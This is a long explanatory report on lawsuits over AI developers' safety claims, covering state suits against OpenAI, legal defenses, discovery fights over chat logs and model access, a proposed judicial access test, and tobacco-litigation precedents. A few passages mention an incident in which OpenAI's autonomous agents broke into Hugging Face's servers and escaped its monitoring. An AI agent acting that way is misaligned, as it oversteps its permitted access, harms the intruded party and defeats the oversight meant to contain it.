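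On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, but they use the same lawyers and their complaints share long passages. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

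The states also use what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Their complaints cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

In these cases, the alleged wrong is the safety claim itself, and the states usually do not have to show that it hurt a particular person. These cases therefore test safety claims more directly than the families' suits do. However, many of the statements at issue are broad assurances, such as that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", which OpenAI may defend as sales talk. A court could also rule for a state because of the age ratings or the data collection, without assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the charges resemble ones the states had brought against Meta, which settled in August, so these cases may also end without a verdict.

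### How defendants end cases early

A defendant can try to end a case before anyone examines its evidence by arguing that the plaintiff has no injury the law recognizes. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive online platforms because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Those platforms were not AI chatbots, but people who say they became dependent on a chatbot could face the same problem. A similar argument helped OpenAI in 2025, when a Georgia judge ruled for the company in a libel suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The reader who saw the accusation had not believed it, and Walters could show no damage. The judge also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The deaths and suicide attempts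 in the California cases, however, plainly count as injuries.

Another defense is that the company owed the plaintiff no duty. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument depends on what the company knew. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that lawyers for victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI's safety team had recommended reporting the attacker's account. OpenAI disputes how the lawyers describe its decisions.

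Time limits have mattered less so far. California generally allows two years to sue over a death, and the Raines sued within five months. The time-limit ruling in *Musk v. Altman* concerned OpenAI's founding promises, not injuries from a model. The limits could matter more when harms develop slowly or when a user learns years later that a safety claim was false.

Causation is a stronger defense for developers, because a suicide or a shooting always involves a person's own decision. Judges often leave causation to a jury if the harm was foreseeable. Garcia's main claims survived the motion to dismiss, so causation did not end her case early. The parties would have contested it at trial, as they will in Raine if that case goes to trial.

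Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It fits chatbots poorly, since the company's own model writes the replies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the early chatbot suits use legal theories that do not depend on Section 230. Social media companies have a better argument for this protection, but a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, and in June the trial judge rejected their post-trial motions based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that the law will remain unsettled until appellate courts rule, and that courts may treat language models differently.

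The First Amendment may be the more serious obstacle. The judge in Garcia declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which left the question open. In October 2026, the widow in the Florida State case argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's motion.

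OpenAI has also lost on a procedural point. In April a federal judge refused to end a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in state court. The judge made no finding about the chatbot.

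### Risks that have not hurt anyone

Private plaintiffs generally need to have lost something already, and someone who fears that a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon has not. In federal court that person would also lack standing, because the Supreme Court requires an actual or imminent injury that affects the plaintiff personally. The case is weaker because everyone shares the danger. Lawyers questioned for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September 2026 doubted that anyone could sue over an existential threat from AI before disaster struck. Courts are therefore least likely to hear cases about the safety claims with the highest stakes, such as those about weapons, loss of control and catastrophic misalignment.

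Suits over false statements avoid part of this problem, because the injury can be financial. An investor who bought shares at an inflated price has lost money even if the model never harms anyone, and a customer may have paid for a product that was less safe than advertised. The fifth count in Raine includes a claim for Adam's subscription fees. But these suits punish only false statements, so they don't apply to a developer that accurately describes its model as dangerous.

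Lawsuits over smaller incidents could also test safety claims. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into in July, could in principle sue for the cost of the intrusion. Its lawyers could then ask how OpenAI contained its agents and what its monitoring had missed, and the answers would be relevant to much larger risks. This works only for dangers that first appear in a minor form, and there may be no minor incident before a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

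A court can also issue an injunction before harm occurs, but a judge will want evidence that the harm is likely and imminent, and the parties would dispute that in a case about catastrophic risk. Injunctions are more realistic after a first injury, when others face the same danger. The Raines ask for age verification, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor. If a court granted all of this, OpenAI would face outside evaluation on terms it had not chosen. The audits would presumably cover the safeguards at issue in the case, not whether the model could help build a weapon.

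State attorneys general can go further because they can usually sue without showing that anyone was injured. The count in Iowa's lawsuit about the testing of AI agents already concerns dangers beyond one user's conversations, and California's attorney general can enforce the state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. But an attorney general still needs some reason to suspect that a statement is false. Elected officials also choose which cases to bring, and they pay more attention to harm to children than to a disputed capability test.

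Legislatures could close more of the gap by creating new liability. A law that made developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm would spare victims from proving carelessness, but nobody could use it until after a catastrophe, when the damage might exceed what the company could pay. A right to sue over an unsupported safety claim, without showing harm, would let a court examine the evidence earlier. State courts could hear such suits if state law allowed them, but federal courts would still require a concrete injury, even if Congress had created the right to sue.

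## Obtaining a developer's internal evidence

Once a case survives the early motions, the plaintiff can demand the developer's own records. For the fictional chatbot, advertised as responding safely in over 99% of conversations with users in crisis, these may include far more than the one test the developer published. Getting them can take years, and by then some may no longer exist.

### What to request

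| Evidence | What it could prove | Why it might not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results of the published test, with every prompt, reply and grade | Whether there were really only 3 failures, and what the developer counted as "safe" | The count may be right even if the test was too easy |
| Discarded or unpublished tests | That the developer had seen worse figures before it made the claim | It may have dropped a test for a good reason, such as a faulty grading program |
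| Launch-review messages | What staff knew, and whether anyone objected | An employee's worry may have been mistaken |
| User logs | How often the chatbot failed with real people | Crisis conversations are rare and hard to find |
| The exact model version, with its instructions and filters | Whether the failures recur when an expert repeats the conversations | The developer may no longer be able to run it |

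Internal messages matter most in negligence and fraud cases, where the plaintiff has to show what the company knew or should have known. Such documents were central to the tobacco and opioid litigation, though a company that expects lawsuits may avoid writing them.

User logs are the best evidence of a failure rate, but a plaintiff needs a very large number of them. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, a random sample of 20 million contains about 20,000 such conversations, and fewer than 200 of those would be failures if the advertised rate is accurate. The developer could offer to find the crisis conversations with its own detection software so that nobody has to search the full sample, but the software would probably miss the same crises it missed when they happened.

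### Preserving the evidence

A company has to start preserving relevant evidence as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually send staff a "litigation hold", an instruction to stop routine deletion. If the company then loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, Federal Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them.

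The copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 shows how such disputes go in practice. The suit is about news articles, but a safety plaintiff would need many of the same kinds of records. Cen and colleagues recount that the Times and the other newspapers suing with it learned only in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving its output logs, which record ChatGPT's conversations with users, even though they had asked for preservation almost a year earlier. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes, ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order over OpenAI's objection. The parties later agreed to end that duty as of September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep saving those connected with websites that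 the publishers named.

The publishers think evidence had already been lost by then. In July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In their motion, they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and kept deleting them after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the jury to hear about this. OpenAI has signaled that it cannot restore deleted data, according to the Daily Herald.

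Deleted logs could also distort a safety case. If people in crisis delete their chats more often than other users do, the chatbot's failure rate will look lower in the remaining logs than it really is.

### Document requests and Rule 26

A plaintiff asks for documents in numbered written requests. In federal court, the developer normally has 30 days to respond and must say whether it is withholding anything because of an objection. The wording of a request matters. In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for a "complete listing of every data sample" in its training datasets, which was bound to draw an objection about the burden. It also asked for documents "sufficient to show" to what extent its articles were in those datasets, which a company can answer with far fewer documents. The plaintiff in the crisis case might start by requesting documents sufficient to show every test of the chatbot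 on simulated users in crisis, published or not. If the response reveals a test of long conversations, the plaintiff can then request everything about that test.

Federal Rule 26 lets a party obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, is not privileged, and is "proportional to the needs of the case". Relevance is easy to show, and the material does not have to be admissible at trial. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor should help anyone suing an AI developer, since the developer has nearly all the information. State courts, including the California court handling the Raines' case, apply their own discovery rules.

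When producing evidence would be a heavy burden, a judge can order a sample first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case, many of the emails the plaintiff wanted were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how much useful material the tapes held, then allowed the restoration but made the plaintiff pay part of the cost.

Judges often have to rely on the company's own description of the burden of producing evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, the court refused access to the raw data behind some of the training sets, relying on a passage in Meta's technical paper that called the raw data "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Cen and colleagues point out that Meta had written the passage to explain why it preferred a small amount of good data. In a case about Michigan's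 automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, a state agency proposed to produce its records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. Opposing lawyers said that one database query would be enough. The judge declined to decide without technical staff from both sides.

The fight over ChatGPT's logs was about relevance as well as burden. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own concession, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. That would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant conversations itself, and that Stein upheld her decision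 in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) explains that even logs without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense.

In March 2026 Wang added another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they predate the filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. A plaintiff in a safety case would have a similar reason to ask for logs from before a safeguard changed, since later logs would show only the improved product.

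The same order gave the plaintiffs parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They knew about the journal because it had come to light in Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

### Depositions

Documents are seldom clear on their own, so lawyers also question the people who wrote or received them. Each side in a federal case can normally take ten depositions of up to seven hours each. It can question named individuals, such as the engineer who ran a test. It can also list topics and require the company to send a witness to answer on its behalf. That witness must prepare to answer for the whole company, so they cannot simply say that another department would know.

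OpenAI sent Vincent Monaco to testify about its data and its ability to search that data. Wang found that he "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered a second deposition, which took place in April 2026, six weeks after the period for gathering facts ended.

The News Plaintiffs say that second deposition contradicted what OpenAI had been telling the court since 2024. At a September 2024 hearing, OpenAI said it did not "currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. According to the plaintiffs, Monaco's testimony showed that the company could run such searches and had already searched for their articles. These are allegations by one side, and the public copy of the motion omits the key testimony. If they are true, this information came out in one day of questioning after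 two years of motions and hearings had failed to reveal it.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs in its defense, to find that complete logs would have shown systematic copying, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. They count at least fourteen earlier motions and eleven hearings on these disputes, litigation that few families could afford. The case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

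Company witnesses have been wrong in other cases. Meta's representative in *Kadrey* testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The plaintiffs found a separate internal database only because a document they had received linked to it. The court allowed further discovery into these matters in November 2025, after it had already ruled for Meta on fair use.

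A judge can also limit what lawyers may ask about. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, homeowners allege that an insurer's automated tools led it to treat Black customers' claims with more suspicion. The court had the parties identify the tools first and leave their workings for later. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, and four company depositions confirmed that it used nearly two dozen tools. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked what the tools were for or whether they could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that the questions went beyond that phase. State Farm then tried to move straight to deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court refused and ordered the next phase of discovery.

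### Subpoenas to outside evaluators

A plaintiff can subpoena documents or testimony from an evaluator that tested the model, even though the evaluator is not a party to the lawsuit. Drafts, rejected findings and correspondence with the developer could show what the published report left out. METR's private report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, contained excerpts of the agents' reasoning that the public has not seen. Confidentiality agreements do not usually block a subpoena, and OpenAI's contracts with evaluators allow disclosures that a court requires.

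Outsiders get more protection than parties to a case. Whoever sends a subpoena must avoid imposing an undue burden, which matters for a small nonprofit with thousands of transcripts to review. Federal Rule 45 also lets a judge cancel a subpoena for the opinions of an expert whom neither side has hired, if those opinions come from a study that no party requested and do not describe the specific events in dispute. METR's tests of downloadable Chinese models might qualify, but an assessment that the developer invited might not, because a party to the case would have requested it.

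A subpoena can also fail to produce evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. He sought records of how the software had treated other applicants. Workday said the records belonged to the employers who use its software. The employers, when subpoenaed, referred him back to Workday, which stores the data on its servers. The same could happen with a chatbot that one company builds on another's model.

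### Testing the model

Federal rules allow a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what the other side holds. So an expert could in principle rerun the outsider's 200 long conversations on the version of the chatbot that the developer tested. The parties would argue about where and how the test should be run.

OpenAI offered to let the newspapers inspect its training data in a "sandbox", rather than handing it over. The sandbox was a controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court accepted this after hearing that searches would take OpenAI just as long as they would take the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts spent over 150 hours searching on two virtual machines. On November 14, 2024, all of their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure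 or file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer reliably trace where their articles had been used. The plaintiffs blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox.

After that, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI should do the searching. They also sent it nearly 500 million formal requests, by OpenAI's count, to admit or deny specific facts. The parties eventually agreed on a method that looks for matching web addresses and matching six-word sequences. It can miss an article that someone paraphrased or republished on another site.

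A safety expert would face similar arrangements and would need access to more than the model, because a chatbot's replies also depend on its standing instructions, its filters and any stored information about the user. Incomplete access can keep an expert from verifying a system's results, as it did when Houston teachers sued over the secret software their school district used to rate them. Under a protective order, the teachers' expert saw far more of the software than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce a single teacher's score, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers and students.

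This problem gets worse over time because developers keep updating and retiring their models. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for eight months may get replies from several versions under one name. When an expert gains access two years later, the developer may no longer run any of them.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easy to keep. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model again is harder because it requires suitable servers, compatible software, and the instructions and filters in use on the relevant day. A lawyer who asks a developer to preserve "the model" should name all of these, along with the dates.

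Even the right version of a chatbot will not reproduce a conversation exactly, because it can give different replies to the same message. Suppose an expert replays a conversation 100 times and gets the dangerous reply 4 times. The plaintiff would argue that the design produces such replies at a predictable rate, and the developer would point to the other 96 replies.

If the developer has deleted the old version of the model, the plaintiff can try to substitute other evidence. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access are often exchangeable, so that detailed test records and logs could partly replace the model itself. The developer may not have broken any rule if it deleted the model before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

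### Privilege, trade secrets and privacy

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer cannot hide a failure rate by emailing it to a lawyer. A related rule protects "work product", the material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A plaintiff can sometimes obtain work product by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no other practical way to get the equivalent, but courts almost never order disclosure of a lawyer's own opinions. The developer has to list what it withholds so the plaintiff can challenge its claims of protection. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege if the client used the legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

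Tests that a developer runs before every release should be hard to withhold, since it would have run them without any lawsuit. Tests that lawyers commission may be easier to withhold. Workday withheld internal bias audits of its software as privileged because its in-house lawyers had directed them. It argued that even the data was protected because a lawyer had chosen which fields to include, and it said it no longer had access to the dataset. The judge asked for further briefing. If such an argument succeeded, a developer could withhold the tests it was most worried about by having its lawyers direct them. In a similar dispute, the publishers suing OpenAI asked for internal analyses made after their suits began, or at least a list of them. The court denied the request but left them free to try again.

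Trade secrecy gives a developer less protection. Judges in civil cases often issue a protective order, which may let only the other side's lawyers and experts see the material. The plaintiff's expert can then use the developer's confidential test to contest the safety claim, but the public can't see it unless someone later persuades the court to unseal it. Some judges avoid ordering disclosure. In the Houston case, the court did not order disclosure of the software's secrets, and reasoned that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". That remedy was possible because the defendant was a public agency that owed its teachers a fair procedure, so a court could not resolve a family's claim against a chatbot developer the same way.

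OpenAI has relied heavily on its users' privacy to argue against disclosing their chat logs. In a letter to Wang, quoted by Willison (2025), it argued that courts would not let plaintiffs suing Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. It made the same argument publicly in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Wang thought users were sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order applied. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, countered that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

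Privacy would be a stronger argument in the crisis case, because people in crisis write about their families, schools and illnesses, and someone who knows them might recognize them even without a name. But redacting too much can ruin the evidence. The publishers say OpenAI redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they became "unusable". In a crisis conversation, redaction might remove the user's age, which would also remove the proof that the chatbot was talking to a child.

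### Having to justify access without the evidence

Cen and colleagues studied why people who challenge automated systems so often fail to get evidence. They gathered cases from their own knowledge, a law casebook and news reports, then found more by following citations and using AI-assisted legal research tools. They coded 13 cases or groups of cases by the arguments companies and agencies had used to resist disclosure. Many of the disputes concerned older software, because few AI cases have reached a final judgment. They chose the cases for relevance, so the collection can show how access disputes go wrong but not how often.

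Companies demand that challengers justify access to internal evidence with evidence they lack, which is circular. They also object that the evidence is secret, private or too expensive to produce. In *Mobley*, a clear example of the circular demand, the plaintiffs asked for the data that Workday had used to check its software for bias. Workday replied that the software was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The court accepted this answer, even though the plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet where the company said it had tested the software statistically for bias.

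Sometimes there is no internal evidence to obtain. In a suit over software that set care budgets for disabled people in Idaho, the court ordered almost everything disclosed, and the plaintiffs learned that the state had never tested the software's accuracy.

The paper argues that, of developers' seven advantages over challengers, expertise, computing power and infrastructure get too little attention. The Times could afford to send experts to a room in San Francisco for weeks, but a plaintiff who couldn't afford that would gain little from the same order.

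Their strongest numerical evidence comes from the DNA program TrueAllele. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of 24 proceedings, and the legal standard made little difference. They refused in 12 of 13 proceedings under the *Frye* standard, which asks whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. They also refused in 3 of 4 under *Daubert* and in 6 of 7 under standards particular to Georgia and Virginia. The three decisions ordering disclosure were among the more recent ones.

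Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about TrueAllele on similar evidence. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, decided in 2015, a California court overturned an order to disclose the program's code because the defense had not shown a specific enough need for it. A defense declaration showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, and patents and articles described the method publicly. The court thought this weakened the case for seeing the code.

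In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court found that a program's validation studies could not show whether its code carried out the method correctly. The court also noted that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 studies. All the studies the state cited predated the version used in the case, and courts elsewhere had relied on the same evidence when they approved the program. The developer had offered access to the code only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a real review impossible and ordered the developer to disclose the code under a protective order.

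A system card is also a developer's own description of its methods and results. A judge who reasoned as in *Chubbs* might think that a detailed card left little need for the raw tests, whereas *Pickett* supports asking who wrote the card and which version of the product it covers. *Pickett* also suggests how a party could justify a request for internal evidence it hasn't seen. The defense could point to a hidden flaw that an audit had found in FST, a different program using the same method. In the crisis case, the 12 failures that the outsider found in 200 long conversations could support a similar request, even if the jury never heard about them.

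Having to justify a request before seeing the evidence is probably a greater obstacle in criminal cases than in civil ones. Defendants in the TrueAllele cases sought code from a company that was not a party, and courts such as the one in *Chubbs* required them to show a specific need for it. A civil plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss normally has to show only that a request is relevant and proportional. The publishers suing OpenAI eventually won orders for 108 million logs.

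### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for disputes over access to a developer's internal evidence. The test draws on existing rules about relevance and proportionality but is not itself law. The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The request fails if the plaintiff could prove the claim without the developer's evidence, or could not prove it even with all of that evidence.

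Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes this stage if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access.

The benefit is roughly what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own. The risk is the developer's possible loss from disclosure, multiplied by the probability of that loss. The developer can offer an alternative, such as a secure room or a neutral expert, but it must serve the plaintiff's purpose equally well and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

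In the crisis case, the baseline might be permission to run long conversations on the exact version of the chatbot. Say this has a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 3. The plaintiff asks for the transcripts of all the developer's crisis tests, which have a benefit of $800,000 and a risk of $200,000. The ratio is 4, which is above the baseline, so the request passes. The plaintiff also asks for a copy of the model's weights. The benefit is $60 million, the cost of training an equivalent model. The risk is $100 million, because there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $5 billion. The ratio is 0.6, so the request fails. The developer could then offer to show the transcripts only in a secure room. Summary statistics would not be enough, because the parties disagree about which replies were safe and an expert would have to read them.

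The formula is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The first part requires a judge to guess what the plaintiff could prove with documents that neither of them has seen. The developer knows most about the risk but has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The formula also counts only the risk to the developer, although the users whose conversations are in the logs have more to lose from a leak.

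Plaintiffs could also manipulate the ratio by combining requests. Suppose a request for a year of the product team's messages has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $100,000. Its ratio of 2 is too low to pass. If the plaintiff adds the transcripts, the combined request has a benefit of $1 million and a risk of $300,000, and its ratio of 3.3 passes. A judge could prevent this by assessing each item separately.

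The definition of benefit causes a deeper problem because the formula has no sensible number for evidence that nobody can recreate. Someone with enough money can rerun a test or even train a similar model, but the most important document in the case may be a message in which an engineer warned, a week before launch, that the chatbot failed in long conversations.

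## What discovery revealed about tobacco and opioids

Lawsuits forced cigarette makers and opioid companies to release tens of millions of pages of internal documents, many of which contradicted what the companies had told the public. These lawsuits are the main precedent for the idea that courts could force similar disclosure from AI developers. Disclosure took decades in both industries, and the documents were much better evidence of what the companies knew than of how much harm their products did.

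### What cigarette makers said and what they knew

In 1953, reports that tobacco tar caused cancer in mice alarmed smokers. On January 4, 1954, all the leading US cigarette makers except Liggett responded with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, an archived copy of the ad, they ran it in more than 400 newspapers to reach an estimated 43 million people. In the ad, which PBS reproduces, the companies cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" who saw "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for independent research through a new committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR).

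Privately, their scientists took the danger more seriously. The fullest account of the internal documents is *Decades of Deceit*, by Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999). All three represented Minnesota against the industry, so they had reason to pick the worst documents, but they give each one's archive number so that readers can check it. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists who visited the American companies reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that nicotine was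 addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

The companies kept denying all this in public for decades. As late as March 1998, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

### Four decades of failed lawsuits

Smokers began suing in the 1950s and got almost nothing. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, the jury found for the companies, and the judge was sure that the jurors had not believed that smoking caused the man's cancer. They never saw Teague's review, which was then seven years old. After the US surgeon general declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the companies changed their defense, arguing that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them.

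The tobacco companies also made lawsuits ruinously expensive for plaintiffs. A lawyer for Reynolds boasted in a 1988 memo that the company had won its cases by making the opposing lawyer spend all of his money. The companies resisted every request for documents and took dozens of depositions from minor witnesses. When they did produce documents, they obtained confidentiality orders that kept plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing them, so each new plaintiff had to start again.

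*Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a New Jersey case from the 1980s, was the first tobacco suit to make a real difference. A pretrial ruling forced the industry to release thousands of pages of confidential documents. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, in the first such award against a cigarette maker. An appeals court overturned it, and the family eventually dropped the case. In a related suit, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' claims of privilege. The appeals court set his ruling aside on procedural grounds and removed him from the case, partly because he had written that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". When the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years of work, the industry had still not paid any money to a smoker.

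### The leak and Minnesota's lawsuit

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages from the company and its British affiliates. No court had ordered their release. The pages described how lawyers had promoted research that kept the health risks of smoking in question and had suppressed research that might settle the matter. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put copies online in 1995, after courts refused to order the university to return them.

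Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994. The companies offered only what they had disclosed in earlier suits, and Minnesota refused. The defendants eventually produced about 35 million pages, nearly 9,000 times as many as Williams had leaked, although many observers had thought that the leak and the New Jersey cases had already produced everything important. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, handed over more than 4 million, and Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than 6 million.

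Getting the tobacco companies' internal documents took years. Company lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "addictive" and "smoking and health". The plaintiffs' most useful early victory was getting parts of the indexes to the companies' files, which company lawyers had compiled for earlier cases. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. The companies first denied having any indexes that the court's order covered, then argued that the indexes were protected work product. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that without an index, five lawyers reading a page a minute would need nine years to get through nine million pages. He ordered the companies to hand over the factual entries, such as dates, authors and titles, and to remove anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion. That dispute alone took sixteen months and eight orders. In a case against an AI developer, the closest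 equivalent to these indexes would be the internal database that lists every evaluation of a model.

Some evidence was abroad. Philip Morris did sensitive research at a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, and a handwritten note in the files of its research director, Thomas Osdene, began "Ship all documents to Cologne". At his deposition, Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Judge Fitzpatrick ruled that Philip Morris also had to search its foreign affiliates' files. American Tobacco never fully obeyed a similar order, and he told the jury that it could assume the missing research would have hurt the company.

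### How lawyers steered the research

The Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) had a board of independent scientists, but industry lawyers selected some of its research. The board's chairman suggested renaming CTR the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The lawyers funded "special projects" that they expected to help in court or with public relations, and they meant to publish the results. If CTR's scientific director disliked a proposal, it could become a "lawyers' special project", which the companies did not plan to publish and later claimed was privileged.

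Lawyers also influenced the companies' own laboratories. Reynolds routed scientific reports through its legal department. One of Rodgman's reports from 1955 was titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" and contained no legal advice. In the list of documents it was withholding, Reynolds described the report only as confidential information to help its lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue". Minnesota learned the title when it received the report in 1998.

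The companies stopped some research. In 1967 Reynolds opened a laboratory for animal experiments, nicknamed the "mouse house", where early inhalation tests produced emphysema. It closed the laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds cited business reasons, but a British American Tobacco memo attributed the closure to a tacit agreement among the heads of the American companies not to do such work.

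The evidence about Philip Morris's nicotine program is weaker than it first appears. The company dismissed Victor DeNoble, who ran experiments on nicotine, in the spring of 1984. Its outside lawyers warned that research like his had "undesirable and dangerous implications" for the industry's position in court. Ciresi and colleagues quote an internal document that infers that this warning led to the dismissal. But the lawyers sent their analysis in July, after DeNoble had gone, so it can't have been the cause, though they may have given similar advice earlier.

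Plans to hide evidence may not always have succeeded. In a 1969 memo, a research director at Reynolds told the legal department that the company would "promptly remove" certain reports from its files if its defense required it. According to Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*, nothing presented in court on the day the jury saw the memo suggested that Reynolds had removed any reports.

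### How Minnesota overcame privilege

The tobacco companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. Minnesota's lawyers argued that scientific research does not become legal advice just because a scientist sends it to a lawyer. They also relied on the crime-fraud exception, and to show that it applied, they compared the Frank Statement and later denials with internal documents the companies had already produced.

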